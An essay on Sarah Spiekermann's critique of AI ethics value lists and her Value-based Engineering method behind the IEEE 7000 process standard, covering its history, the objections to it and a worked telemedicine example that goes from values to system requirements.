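# Sarah Spiekermann's critique of AI ethics principle lists and her case for a process standard

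## Spiekermann, the value lists and the IEEE 7000 standard

Sarah Spiekermann is a professor of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna) who writes about the ethics of computer systems. Much of her work responds to the value lists that companies, governments and expert bodies began publishing in the late 2010s. These lists set out general principles, such as privacy or fairness, that an organization says its technology should respect. Spiekermann holds that such lists give engineers no method for building an ethical system and can hide what matters in a given case. She wants developers to begin with the people a system will affect, find out which values are at stake for them, and turn those values into requirements step by step. She calls her method Value-based Engineering (VBE). It informed IEEE 7000, a technical standard published in 2021 by the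 Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association.

### Career and main works

Spiekermann came to computer ethics from business. According to European Forum Alpbach's *Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff*, a dated CV, she studied business administration from 1992 to 1997, worked as a consultant at A.T. Kearney until 1999, and was a strategic marketing manager at the software company Openwave in 2002 and 2003. She did her doctoral and postdoctoral work at Humboldt University in Berlin in the years around her Openwave job. She has held her chair in Vienna since 2009.

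Spiekermann developed her method in two books, one published before the standard and one after. In the textbook *Ethical IT Innovation*, Spiekermann (2016) considered how future technology might strengthen or damage values such as knowledge, freedom, health, trust, friendship and dignity, taking each in turn. She then went through the stages of building a system, from choosing a project to designing it, and proposed an "Ethical System Development Life Cycle". She later said the textbook had not solved the central problem of how to get from a lofty value such as dignity to a particular system feature by steps that someone else can trace. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe the 2016 version of value-based engineering (VBE) as a "primitive form" of what came later. Till Winkler was her doctoral student and also sat on the group that wrote the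 standard.

From 2016 to 2021 Spiekermann was co-initiator and vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 project. Her handbook for companies, *Value-Based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023), explains how to apply the method and the standard together, with case studies and forms to fill in. Its publisher advertises it as the only available guide to complying with IEEE 7000.

### The value lists

To describe what she is arguing against, Spiekermann usually points to a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich. They found 84 documents in which institutions set out ethical principles for artificial intelligence, and sorted the principles into eleven themes. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18.

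| Theme | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the terms the survey grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
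| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No theme appeared in all 84 documents, though the first five appeared in more than half. Institutions also agreed less than these counts suggest, because they used the same word for different things. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a later review of 200 such documents, repeats an example from an earlier comparison of 36, involving two documents that a survey counting words would list together under privacy. Under a Chinese white paper of 2018, AI systems could gather information beyond what people had consented to without this counting as a breach of privacy. An Indian discussion paper called for the government to make the public aware enough to give real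 consent.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, issued two of the best-known lists. In *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann (2021) names IBM and Microsoft as companies with lists of their own. IBM committed itself to accountability, explainability and fairness, among other things. Such lists are still in use. The OECD revised its principles in 2024, and the preamble of the European Union's AI Act, adopted that year, recalls the expert group's seven principles.

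### Value Sensitive Design

Engineers who wanted more than a list could already turn to Value Sensitive Design (VSD), a family of methods from the 1990s for bringing human values into the design of technology. Its best-known proponent is Batya Friedman. *About VSD* describes three kinds of investigation that designers move back and forth between. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom a system affects and what a value such as privacy means in that setting. In the empirical one, they study the people concerned, and in the technical one, they examine how the system's features help or hinder the values. Designers using VSD also consider indirect stakeholders, people whom a system affects although they never use it, such as a neighbour who walks past a doorbell camera. Toolkits such as the Envisioning Cards help practitioners do this work. Projects that have used the cards include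 one on mobile phones for homeless young people in the United States and others on national health systems in East Africa.

In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) call the VSD community the main predecessor of VBE. They keep its distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders and its insistence on working with both early on. They also keep its conceptual analysis, in which an expert draws on law and philosophy to fill out stakeholders' accounts of a value.

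They claim to go beyond VSD in three ways. VBE uses named ethical theories to prompt stakeholders, whereas VSD leaves the choice of theory open. It spells out how a value becomes a system requirement. And it calls for companies to rebuild their whole innovation process around values, which is a much larger demand than adding an ethics exercise to a project. VBE also has its own vocabulary, which Spiekermann derived partly from the German philosopher Max Scheler. Scheler held that values exist independently of what anyone thinks of them, and that people become aware of them by feeling.

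Her main complaint about VSD concerns procedure. By 2022 the approach had more than 200 case studies, but Spiekermann and Winkler argue that it still had no strict process model companies could follow consistently. Many technology firms organize their work around defined activities and roles. If nobody has written down who does what, and in what order, the work is hard to schedule and harder to check afterwards.

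This is a fair description of VSD, but what it describes may not be a defect. *About VSD* presents adapting methods to each design situation as part of the skill. A research team may well prefer that freedom, while a company that has to justify its design choices to an auditor may not. Spiekermann and Winkler write only that "some might desire" more rigor. In the 2020 paper they also attributed industry's slow uptake of ethical design to twentieth-century economics, which they said had narrowed the word "value" to mean profit. A clearer procedure would not do much about that.

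### Process standards and product standards

Spiekermann wanted a process standard, which prescribes the steps an organization must go through and the records it must keep. A product standard, by contrast, fixes the properties that a finished product must have. A standard for electrical plugs, for example, gives the dimensions of the pins, and an inspector with a gauge can check a plug without knowing anything about the factory that made it. Under a process standard, the auditor checks how the organization worked, so compliance doesn't guarantee a good product.

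IEEE 7000 is a process standard that leaves the project team, the stakeholder groups and the organization's leaders to decide which values a system should serve. The scope clause of the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), excludes specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. According to a later clause, the processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical". So two companies could each build a care robot for a nursing home (one of the standard's own examples), both conform, and end up with quite different robots, one designed around the residents' independence and the other around their safety.

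The same text warns that the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the "moral capabilities and choices" of the people who use the standard. An organization that conforms can show that it asked the questions and recorded the answers, but its conformity doesn't prove that the answers were good.

The standard is also better suited to systems with a known context of use, such as an AI chat system for medical advice, than to generic camera systems or computer chips. These could end up in many different products, so nobody can say yet who the stakeholders are.

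### How the standard came about

The project, then called P7000, was authorized on 30 June 2016 (IEEE, 2021). The working group started from Spiekermann's textbook, and she wrote the first full draft in the summer of 2017. More than 30 experts belonged to the group, and Spiekermann and Winkler count over 1,000 written comments and change requests in four rounds between 2017 and 2020.

Some disagreements were about wording, such as how to put moral philosophy into terms an engineer could use. The deeper ones were over how a global standard could respect human rights if not every country shares them, and how companies that pursue profit could be ethical at all. The group also decided against a standard mainly about AI or "ethical algorithms" because it thought this would narrow the mission too much, so IEEE 7000 covers products and services of all kinds.

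Spiekermann started the IEEE 7000 project, supplied its first ideas and wrote its first draft, which a committee then spent years changing. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* describes her as the leader of the five-year project, but the standard lists Ali Hessami as chair and Spiekermann as vice-chair. Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the IEEE Standards Association at the time, credits her with inspiring and initiating the standard, though in an endorsement of her handbook, which is likely to be generous.

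Seventy-seven experts took part in the ballot, and 93 percent of the votes were in favour. IEEE's standards board approved the text on 16 June 2021, and IEEE published it on 15 September. In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, using a fast-track procedure for adopting finished IEEE texts. IEEE lists the standard as active, with no revision under way, and its use is voluntary.

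The ballot and the ISO number are evidence that a large group of specialists found the text acceptable, but they do not test whether the process works. IEEE states in the standard's front matter that it does not independently evaluate or verify the soundness of judgments in its standards. Evidence about results has to come from people who have used the standard.

### What belongs to the standard and what to Spiekermann

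Spiekermann helped write the standard and promotes a method built around it, so readers can easily mistake her views for IEEE's. Her papers from 2020, 2021 and 2022 each carry a note that they do not necessarily represent the position of IEEE or the working group. She also writes that her recommended path from values to system features matches IEEE 7000 only "in large parts". In the handbook, she points out where she thinks the standard's definitions or advice fall short.

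Some of the differences are only in terminology. In VBE, a "value quality" is a concrete way in which a larger value is shown or undermined, as informed consent is for privacy. The working group preferred the term "value demonstrator". Other differences affect what a company would do. The 14 requirements and 20 recommendations in the 2020 paper are for companies that adopt VBE, and an auditor checking conformity with IEEE 7000 would not necessarily ask for all of them. VBE also allows ordinary iterative development for values that Spiekermann thinks do not need rigorous risk analysis, such as the compassion of a voice assistant.

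The IEEE 7000 standard is less strict about value lists than Spiekermann is. She wants project teams to explore a system's context before any list can influence them. The standard also has teams gather values from stakeholders, but its statement of purpose gives transparency, sustainability, privacy, fairness and accountability as examples, and it has a non-binding annex called "Typical ethical values".

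Spiekermann and Winkler also make a promise for VBE that the working group did not make for IEEE 7000. They argue that respecting the usual principles does not entitle anyone to call a system "really 'ethical'", in the sense that its purpose is to serve the good. They say VBE supplies what is missing by building systems on a positive value mission.

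## Why Spiekermann finds value lists insufficient, and the case for keeping them

Spiekermann makes four complaints about value lists, though her papers tend not to separate them. She says that lists seldom define their terms or include guidance for engineers on applying them, and that they are too short and general to cover what matters in a particular system. She also says that they steer designers' attention toward whatever is on them, and that they are mostly about avoiding harm. The evidence is much better for some of these complaints than for others.

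### Definitions and a route to practice

Spiekermann and Winkler complained in 2020 that most of the documents in the Jobin survey do not properly define the principles they call for, so readers never learn what privacy or dignity is. They added that none of the documents offers systematic guidance on putting principles into practice. In 2021 Spiekermann supported this by quoting the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who wrote in 2019 that the truly difficult part of ethics, turning theories and values into good practice, gets "kicked down the road like the proverbial can".

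In her voice assistant example, an engineer doesn't know which privacy worry a user has. The user may want the company not to sell what it learns about him, the device not to record without permission, or his data to be secure. Engineers can secure the data, but management decides whether to sell it. A team could address one of these worries, ignore the others and sincerely claim to respect privacy.

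This is the best supported of the four complaints, although "none" is too strong. IBM's principles come from a document subtitled "a practical guide for designers & developers", and in 2020 the European Commission's expert group published an Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) to help organizations apply its principles. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), who work on VSD, also offer a method that starts from a list in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*. They take four of the expert group's principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and place seven narrower norms under them, from which designers derive requirements. The norm of "situational fairness", for example, requires a team to remove from its data any variables that are irrelevant to the outcome, and any proxies for them. So the lack of a method may be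 a reason to add one to the lists rather than to set them aside.

It is also unclear whether the people who wrote the lists meant them as design methods. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Van Maanen (2022) criticizes principle lists but also collects the reasons researchers give for writing them, which include preparing the ground for legislation, setting standards of behaviour and encouraging moral leadership in organizations. A list may prepare the ground for a law well even if it is useless to a programmer.

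A company that presents its list as its way of building responsible systems can't use this defence. Van Maanen notes that companies take more part in producing guidelines than in enforcing them. He also mentions, second-hand, a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on software engineers' behaviour. He leaves open whether the result holds elsewhere, but it is what we would expect if Spiekermann's first complaint is right.

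### What short lists leave out

Spiekermann's main example of the second complaint compares two voice assistants and comes from a 2018 essay in the magazine Aeon. As she tells it, when a user in 2017 said "I am so sad", an American Alexa device replied "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", while the assistant of the Russian company Yandex replied "No one said life is a fun event". The American reply conveys closeness and compassion, while the Russian one suggests mental toughness and discipline. Children may grow up talking to these devices, so she thinks the choice between such replies could influence how people approach life. Yet she finds none of these values on the usual lists, not even among the eleven themes of the Jobin survey.

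Lists would barely help in choosing between the two replies even if, as a defender could argue, compassion falls under well-being, which the survey grouped with beneficence. Both design teams could claim to serve the user's well-being, one by comforting her and the other by toughening her up. The example is therefore a better argument that lists are too general than that they are too short, because adding more words wouldn't settle the matter. VBE offers no ready answer either, since Spiekermann asks which reply is right and leaves the innovation team to work it out.

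Her example of airport scanners fits her argument less well. Spiekermann's (2023) handbook chapter *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* describes the full-body scanners that airports began to install after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some designs exposed intimate details of passengers' bodies. Another showed staff only a stick figure, which removed the apparent conflict between privacy and security and gave its manufacturer a commercial advantage. But passengers still had to stand with their hands up, as if under arrest, and Spiekermann argues that this deprived them of dignity, comfort and the sense of being trusted. At least one European competitor then offered a scanner that let people keep their hands down.

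Spiekermann tells the story to show that privacy and security were not the only values involved. She is right, but dignity and trust are both among the survey's eleven themes, and a team with all eleven in front of it might have asked about the posture sooner. The word "dignity" probably would not have made anyone think of raised arms, though, and someone likely had to stand in the machine to notice the problem.

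In the same chapter she reports seeing a large military project try to apply ALTAI to a system for a jet. The team struggled to find any privacy or well-being issues, because a pilot in battle has other concerns. She doesn't name the project, so readers can't check the story. The pilot is also only one of the people affected. VBE covers indirect stakeholders too, and for a military jet these include people on the ground. Safety and human control matter a great deal to them, and both are on the ALTAI list.

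An episode from medical ethics that van Maanen retells better supports starting from the context. In the 1970s Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin sat on an American national commission on research with human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds but could usually agree on what to do about a specific issue. They began to disagree when they discussed the moral reasoning behind their decisions. The commission still published one of the best-known lists of principles in research ethics, the Belmont Report of 1979, so starting from cases evidently doesn't stop a group from writing a list later.

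### The fashion shop and priming

The claim that lists narrow what designers notice is the most interesting of the four, but it has the weakest evidence. Spiekermann bases it on an exercise at WU Vienna, in which innovation management students thought through a system for tracking customers' locations inside a fashion shop, meant to help older people with their shopping. One group first received a list of values that included privacy, and these students named privacy as the most important ethical challenge.

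A control group received no list. These students visited the shop, talked with older customers and concluded that the most important value the app could provide was "help". The app could let customers call a sales assistant quickly, find their way around the shop and save time. The students also learned that privacy became secondary to customers once they got real help in exchange for their location data.

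Spiekermann attributes this to priming, meaning that the list had fixed the first group's attention on privacy before they looked at anything else. But the control group had not only worked without a list but also visited the shop. Students who had read the list might still have come up with "help" after an hour with the customers. Students who stayed in the classroom without a list might have said privacy anyway, because it is the obvious worry about a tracking app. To separate the two effects, she would have needed a group that read the list and then visited the shop, and another that did neither. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 article gives the group sizes.

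The two groups of students also seem to have answered different questions. As Spiekermann reports it, the group with the list named the biggest ethical challenge, while the group that went to the shop named the greatest benefit, so both could be right. Her handbook chapter appears to describe the same case, but there she writes of an innovation team so primed for privacy that it was "not open to seeing the true concerns of retail customers", which is a stronger claim than the exercise supports.

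The controlled study that van Maanen mentions raises a further doubt, because it would be odd for guidelines to strongly affect what designers notice if they have no effect on what engineers do. Both findings could be true, since a list might determine which issues come up in a workshop and still change nothing in the code. But anyone who holds that lists are both ineffective and distorting needs to explain how.

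Keeping a team unprimed would be hard. Spiekermann and Winkler make this the responsibility of the Value Lead, a specialist who guides the project and whom they also expect to know widely accepted principles such as privacy and transparency in detail. Many of the stakeholders will have heard of privacy too. VBE's questions from ethical theory presumably also steer attention. Spiekermann has to assume that open questions narrow people's thinking less than a list of answers does. That assumption is plausible and could be tested with the same kind of experiment.

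### Avoiding harm and doing good

In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler call the lists "harm-avoiding". A team can satisfy every item on such a list and still build something that benefits nobody. For example, a tracking app for the fashion shop could protect its users' privacy perfectly without helping them.

This complaint fits the five most common themes fairly well, and those are the ones Spiekermann usually discusses. It fits the sixth, beneficence, badly. Spiekermann herself notes that ALTAI includes social and environmental well-being. Such entries lack any detail about the good in question, so this complaint largely reduces to the one about generality.

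Umbrello and van de Poel found a similar gap in the seven norms they used, even though these came from research on "AI for social good". They distinguish between values that a design should respect and values that it should promote, and they argue that a system must explicitly aim to promote some values if it is to do more than avoid harm. But they take these aims from another list, the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which they regard as the best available approximation of what people collectively think worthwhile. Spiekermann would probably find the goals too remote from any product. "Good health" is a fine aim for a telemedicine platform, but a founder couldn't use it to decide between building a quick referral service for patients and a network where doctors advise each other.

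### What Spiekermann concedes

Spiekermann wants companies to keep the lists. She calls the listed values "hygiene factors", a term from management theory for conditions that cause trouble when they are missing and earn little credit when they are present. She writes that it would be a major step forward if universities taught the five most common values properly and companies built them rigorously into every system. She also grants that public commitments make people more aware of these values and get engineers working on them.

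The handbook has the fullest version of this concession. Spiekermann wants every system engineer to learn how to provide for safety, privacy, fairness and the rest, and says a system without them would be hard to operate, sell and maintain. In her view, these values make a product "good enough to stay in the market" but not particularly ethical. She calls the use of lists "counterproductive, at least in the initial value exploration phase", so her objection is mainly to teams that consult a list too early or consult nothing else.

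In *Value-based engineering vs the Silicon Valley Zeitgeist* (Social Europe, 2021), an essay for a general audience, Spiekermann attributes the lists to institutions' fascination with the "singularity", the moment when, according to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, machine intelligence will overtake our own. She argues that the OECD, the Commission's expert group and others drew up values for a science-fiction future that need not happen, when digital technology already had problems such as poor software quality, business models built on surveillance, and hate and addiction on social networks. She asks why people discuss safety, transparency and fairness only for AI, or even only for "high-risk" AI, when every digital system needs them.

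That last question is a good one, and it follows from treating the values as hygiene factors. Spiekermann's history is more doubtful. She offers no evidence of what the institutions were thinking, and in her conference paper of the same year she gave a second cause, the ethical problems of existing systems, such as biased software used by judges. Van Maanen describes a more commercial motive. A company can publish principles to deflect concerns about its conduct, and with so many lists available, it can pick the principles that restrict it least. A better design method would do little about such a company.

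### The case for keeping lists

The simplest argument for a list is that it is quick to use. Spiekermann admits that VBE takes more time, money and cooperation than companies are used to giving. A small team with a deadline may do nothing else about ethics, and with a list it would at least ask a few questions it would otherwise have skipped.

A list also doesn't have to consist mostly of technical values, though Spiekermann says the usual ones do. Friedman and her colleagues proposed a list of thirteen values for VSD, which Umbrello and van de Poel reproduce. It includes privacy, informed consent and freedom from bias, but also courtesy, identity and calmness. The designers of the two voice assistants could have made use of "courtesy". VSD has combined such a list with its fieldwork from early on.

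Spiekermann answers the argument from time by saying that the savings are false. She argues that large technology companies underestimated the ethical implications of their systems at the start and now have to pay for lawyers or for rebuilding, because values are hard and expensive to add later. This is a good reason to think about values early, but a list lets companies do that cheaply. VBE justifies its extra expense only if it identifies important issues that a list would have missed.

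A list can also protect values that a company shouldn't let its stakeholders give up. The older customers in the fashion shop were willing to trade their location data for help. They may not have known what a retailer can do with months of that data, and they couldn't consent for customers who weren't there. Umbrello and van de Poel make a more general case, writing about VSD and not about Spiekermann. They grant that a list can miss values that matter in a specific situation and that asking people may uncover them. But they argue that stakeholders may fail to express important values, that the team may have overlooked people who matter, and that some of what stakeholders value may have no ethical importance.

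Spiekermann's own philosophy gives her a reason to accept this. Following Scheler, Spiekermann and Winkler hold that a chief executive who thinks privacy is outdated cannot change the fact that it is valuable. If that is right, neither can a customer. VBE therefore has the organization check its stakeholders' ranking against the law and human rights agreements. In 2021 Spiekermann wrote that in the fashion shop this check would put privacy ahead of help in the end. A year later Spiekermann and Winkler wrote only that privacy "might be" ranked first, or at least high enough to comply. If the 2021 version is right, the students with the list started with the same top priority that the full method ends with. The real argument for going to the shop is that it reveals "help", which the students had missed.

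A further argument about AI is that some of its problems are hard for anyone to foresee. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for closer inspection. To avoid bias, the designers leave out ethnicity, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The system may still pick up bias from unrepresentative training data or from the past judgments of the officials it learns to imitate. Even if the designers deal with all of this, the system may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can easily find by inspecting the network.

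Interviews with taxpayers at the start of the project would probably not reveal this. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want AI designers to begin with a value list made for AI, add values that stakeholders raise, and keep monitoring the system after its release.

A case in Spiekermann's own handbook supports keeping the lists. A university wanted to automate the reading of applicants' motivation letters, so the project team fed a year's worth of letters into an outside AI service, which returned scores for motivation and personality. The student who led the project had almost no idea how the service arrived at them. After some research, he found out that the provider had trained it on Twitter data, so the scores were probably meaningless for this purpose. Spiekermann thinks the university should have asked students how they felt about a machine reading their letters. Students could certainly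 have answered that, but they could not have told anyone about the training data. Spiekermann uses the case to illustrate the value of transparency, the most common theme on the lists.

The closest her work comes to an answer is VBE's conceptual analysis, in which an expert expands on what stakeholders said about a value. If they raised privacy, for example, the expert might add the right to move data to another provider. This helps when stakeholders understand a value only in part, but it helps less when nobody mentions a value, because as Spiekermann describes it, the expert fills out the values stakeholders have already raised. If no one brings up bias, the team may not think about it until it checks its priorities against laws and guidelines, after it has already formed a view of what the system is for.

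## How the process turns stakeholders' values into system requirements

According to Spiekermann's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2021), the standard has four main processes. Teams explore the system's concept and context, elicit and rank values, write ethical value requirements, and then design the system to address whatever could stop it from meeting them. Another process, transparency management, runs alongside these and produces the records.

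VBE follows much the same order in more detail. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate it with a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, which planned to let patients describe their problem to a general practitioner by video. The practitioner would then refer them to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly.

### Preparation

Before a project starts, the organization has to meet five conditions. It must be willing to involve a wide range of stakeholders, run its projects openly, care about quality, have leaders committed to ethical values, and set aside enough time and resources. It also needs a Value Lead, a specialist who helps engineers, product managers and executives understand each other. They share responsibility for ethics, so under the standard the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics". Spiekermann and Winkler would rather give the role to someone permanent, such as the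 product manager, than to a consultant who leaves after the first release.

The team then turns its rough idea of the service into a concept of operations, which outlines the system's parts, data flows and outside partners, and the settings in which people will use it. The start-up, for example, wanted to use another company's video software and store patients' records with a cloud provider. If hackers broke into the provider's servers, patients would stop trusting the start-up, however well it had protected its own. Companies that follow VBE therefore include their immediate partners in the analysis and turn down any whose systems they can't inspect.

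The outline should also cover the political setting. Spiekermann and Winkler imagine a household robot that must always tell the truth. If the family is hiding a dissident, this seemingly harmless rule will make the robot give him away to the police at the door.

With this outline, the team can work out whom the system affects. The start-up listed 20 stakeholders, including students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, older people without internet access, and young doctors who had not yet earned a good rating. Spiekermann and Winkler want the representatives to include critics of the system, for instance from non-governmental organizations. Under their discussion rules, which they take from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, everyone takes part as an equal and may question any claim. However, the company still chooses whom to invite, so it could probably pick mild critics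 if it wanted to.

### The three questions

The representatives start from the concept of operations and imagine that the system is in wide use. They then answer three questions, each from a different school of moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism** judges actions by their consequences. What good and bad effects could the system have on direct and indirect stakeholders?
- **Virtue ethics** is about good character. What would long-term use of the system do to the character of the people it affects?
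- **Duty ethics**, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is about principles that everyone should follow. Which of the values at stake matter so much to the participants that they would want society to protect them?

Spiekermann has participants assume that the system is widely used because many harms appear only when a system has many users or dominates its market. At the start-up, the question about character raised the concern that the doctors might become competitive and dishonest if they had to rate one another.

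Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) explain in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* why the duty question comes last. People who begin with principles may mistake what their industry already believes in, such as growth or innovation, for an ethical duty. If they answer the duty question last, they can choose the most important values from those they have already found.

All three schools are Western, which is awkward for a global standard. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that most traditions have an idea of good character, and compare Aristotle's virtuous person with the *junzi* of Confucian ethics. They also expect people from different cultures to name different duties. Teams can add a fourth question based on the philosophy or religion of the region where people will use the system. IEEE 7000 encourages this, and the 2020 version of VBE required it, although the start-up's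 stakeholders answered only the three Western questions.

### Preferences and moral values

Critics of VSD have long complained that asking people what they value elicits their wishes as well as their moral values. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, quote the ethicist Noëmi Manders-Huits, who found that VSD had no method for telling moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some authors have listed morning tea and a walk in the woods as values.

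Jacobs and Huldtgren add that even if a survey showed that everyone holds a certain value, it would not follow that they should hold it. Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn went further and proposed an alternative to VSD that starts from virtues. Umbrello replied in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* that designers could keep VSD and add the practice of virtue to it.

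None of these critics was writing about VBE, and Spiekermann largely agrees with them. Her three questions only partly answer their criticism. The utilitarian question covers every conceivable benefit and harm, so morning tea would count if the system affected it at all. The duty question is a better filter, since few people would want society to protect their tea. But the answers still reflect what participants believe ought to matter, and they could be wrong. Scheler's view that people perceive real values through feeling would solve this problem, but a reader who doesn't accept it still has the problem Jacobs and Huldtgren raised.

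Spiekermann gives two reasons for choosing these three theories. They are the best established, at least in Western ethics teaching, and her institute's research suggests that each brings up values the others miss. The first reason only appeals to convention. The second is better, but it supports using several theories more than it supports these three. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes a version of VSD for healthcare robots that Aimee van Wynsberghe built on care ethics, with attentiveness and responsiveness among its basic elements. A care ethics question about how a system changes the way people look after each other would have suited a telemedicine platform well.

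Jacobs and Huldtgren object instead that the grand theories are too abstract to settle a particular case. They prefer "mid-level" principles, such as those Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medical ethics, because people who disagree about theory can often agree on them. This is close to recommending a value list. Their objection has less force against VBE's elicitation step, because the theories only have to give people ideas there, and an abstract question can do that even if it can't settle a case.

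Steven Umbrello is more critical of such theories in his master's thesis, *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018). He argues that utilitarianism and duty ethics handle clear cases well but fail in unusual ones, including those that new technologies raise, and that designers need moral imagination instead. VBE already partly meets this need by asking participants to imagine a future with the system in it.

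### Scheler's three layers

Stakeholders rarely answer in clear value terms. One of the start-up's representatives wondered whether patients would lie in the video chat to get a quick sick note, and whether the platform encouraged this "lack of accountability". The representative named accountability, but the value expert (the 2020 paper's term for the Value Lead) had to work out that the concern was also about honesty. The expert interprets all the answers in this way and sorts them into groups, each made up of a core value, such as privacy, and its value qualities.

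The vocabulary comes partly from Scheler and has three layers. The top layer is the core value, which people desire for its own sake. The middle layer is its value qualities, and the bottom layer is value dispositions, the system features that make those qualities possible.

*How Value-based Engineering is Life Engineering* explains the difference using security as an example. An engineer can't build security into a system, but she can encrypt the data. Encryption is a disposition that makes the data confidential, and confidentiality is a value quality that a security expert can appreciate. Confidentiality and other qualities, such as data integrity, together make up the core value of security.

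The start-up's chief executive cared about equality because he thought richer patients often had better access to good specialists. One of the value qualities under equality concerned bias, since a doctor who knew that a patient had no insurance might take less care. A possible disposition was to leave insurance status off the doctor's screen. The layers make it easier to get from the word "equality" to a missing field on a screen by dividing the work into smaller steps. They are useful even to someone who doubts Scheler's metaphysics, because a team can file informed consent under privacy without believing that privacy exists independently of human opinion.

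To choose the core values for the start-up, the researchers counted how often each value came up, but they warn that a count can rank common values above more important ones that few people mention. They therefore tell the value expert to trust his or her own judgment and then check the result with the stakeholders.

An expert then adds to each group through conceptual analysis, a step VBE adopted from VSD. The start-up's stakeholders understood privacy as control over their health data, security and anonymity. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds, among other things, data quality and a legitimate basis for any further use. Spiekermann's accounts differ on when this step should happen. In the 2022 article it comes before the ranking, so executives rank a fuller idea of privacy. In the 2020 paper and the handbook it comes after the ranking, which saves work on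 values that rank low.

### Ranking the values

Executives and stakeholder representatives next rank the core values, using seven criteria from the standard. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organization must not treat people merely as a means to an end, and its leaders must be able to take responsibility for the ranking under their personal principles. The organization should respect any ethical principles it has already adopted and be able to commit to the ranking in its business mission. It should also preserve the environment as far as possible and consider existing ethical guidelines.

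A ranking of values matters most when two values conflict and engineers have to choose between them. Spiekermann and Winkler wrote in 2022 that VBE does not treat core values as trade-offs, but in 2020 they had accepted that engineers sometimes face such choices. For these cases they turned to Scheler, who thought that values have a natural order, in which higher values last longer, satisfy people more deeply and depend less on other things for their worth. Respect between doctors, for example, ranks above a database's efficiency, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for. Scheler's order helps much less when both values are good in themselves, as patients' health and privacy are.

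Published guidelines come back into the process at the ranking step, along with law and human rights agreements. In the fashion shop, privacy can move back above help at this step. Lists can also enter through the expert's additions to each group and through the Value Lead's own training. So Spiekermann keeps lists but moves them to a later step, in the hope that the team has by then noticed things that aren't on them. This position is milder than one would expect from her 2021 paper, which has a section headed "value lists overlook the ethically relevant".

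Executives have great influence at this stage. At the start-up, the researchers laid out the groups of values on a table and rearranged them with the chief executive to see what kind of company each order would produce. They thought either equality or doctors' knowledge could sensibly come first, and they recommended knowledge, which would have made the platform a place where doctors helped each other with difficult diagnoses, with patients' data stored securely for that purpose. The chief executive chose equality, which meant a simple help desk that stored little data and passed patients on quickly. The method allowed this, and equality is a respectable priority, but after a long process of consulting other people, he alone decided what the company would build.

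Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, reviewed 18 approaches to ethical design and found none based on the assumption that designers have little power over what they make. They argue that such methods therefore neglect the corporate pressures on designers. VBE accounts for these pressures better than a method that leaves everything to the designer, because it brings managers into the process. But it also means that people with a financial interest in the product help decide which values come first.

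Spiekermann and Winkler require executives to sign off on the value priorities. The stakeholder representatives should broadly support these priorities, and top managers should not settle the matter by "brute force". The priorities must stay within the law and human rights, and the organization must consider dropping the project. At the end, the leaders sign a public statement of the values they have put first. An auditor could check the signatures, but it would be harder to tell whether the representatives felt free to disagree.

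### From informed consent to a testable requirement

Designers who use VSD also have to turn values into requirements, and they are often vague about how they do it. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. Most of the technical investigations involved translating values into design requirements, but few of the researchers used a predefined method.

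In VBE, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements (EVRs) for each pair of a core value and a value quality. An EVR states what the organization or the system must do to achieve that quality. The team then looks for threats, meaning anything that could prevent the EVR from being met, and chooses a control against each one. The table shows one such chain for the telemedicine platform. The EVR is based on Spiekermann and Winkler's example, while the threat, control and threshold are illustrations with made-up figures.

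| Link in the chain | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| EVR | Patients can give consent easily, using information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand |
| Threat (illustration) | The consent form covers half the screen until the patient agrees, so patients agree without reading it |
| Control (illustration) | A short summary in plain language, with "accept" and "decline" buttons of the same size |
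| Threshold (illustration) | At least 45 out of 50 lay testers can say afterwards who will receive their data, and declining takes no more taps than accepting |

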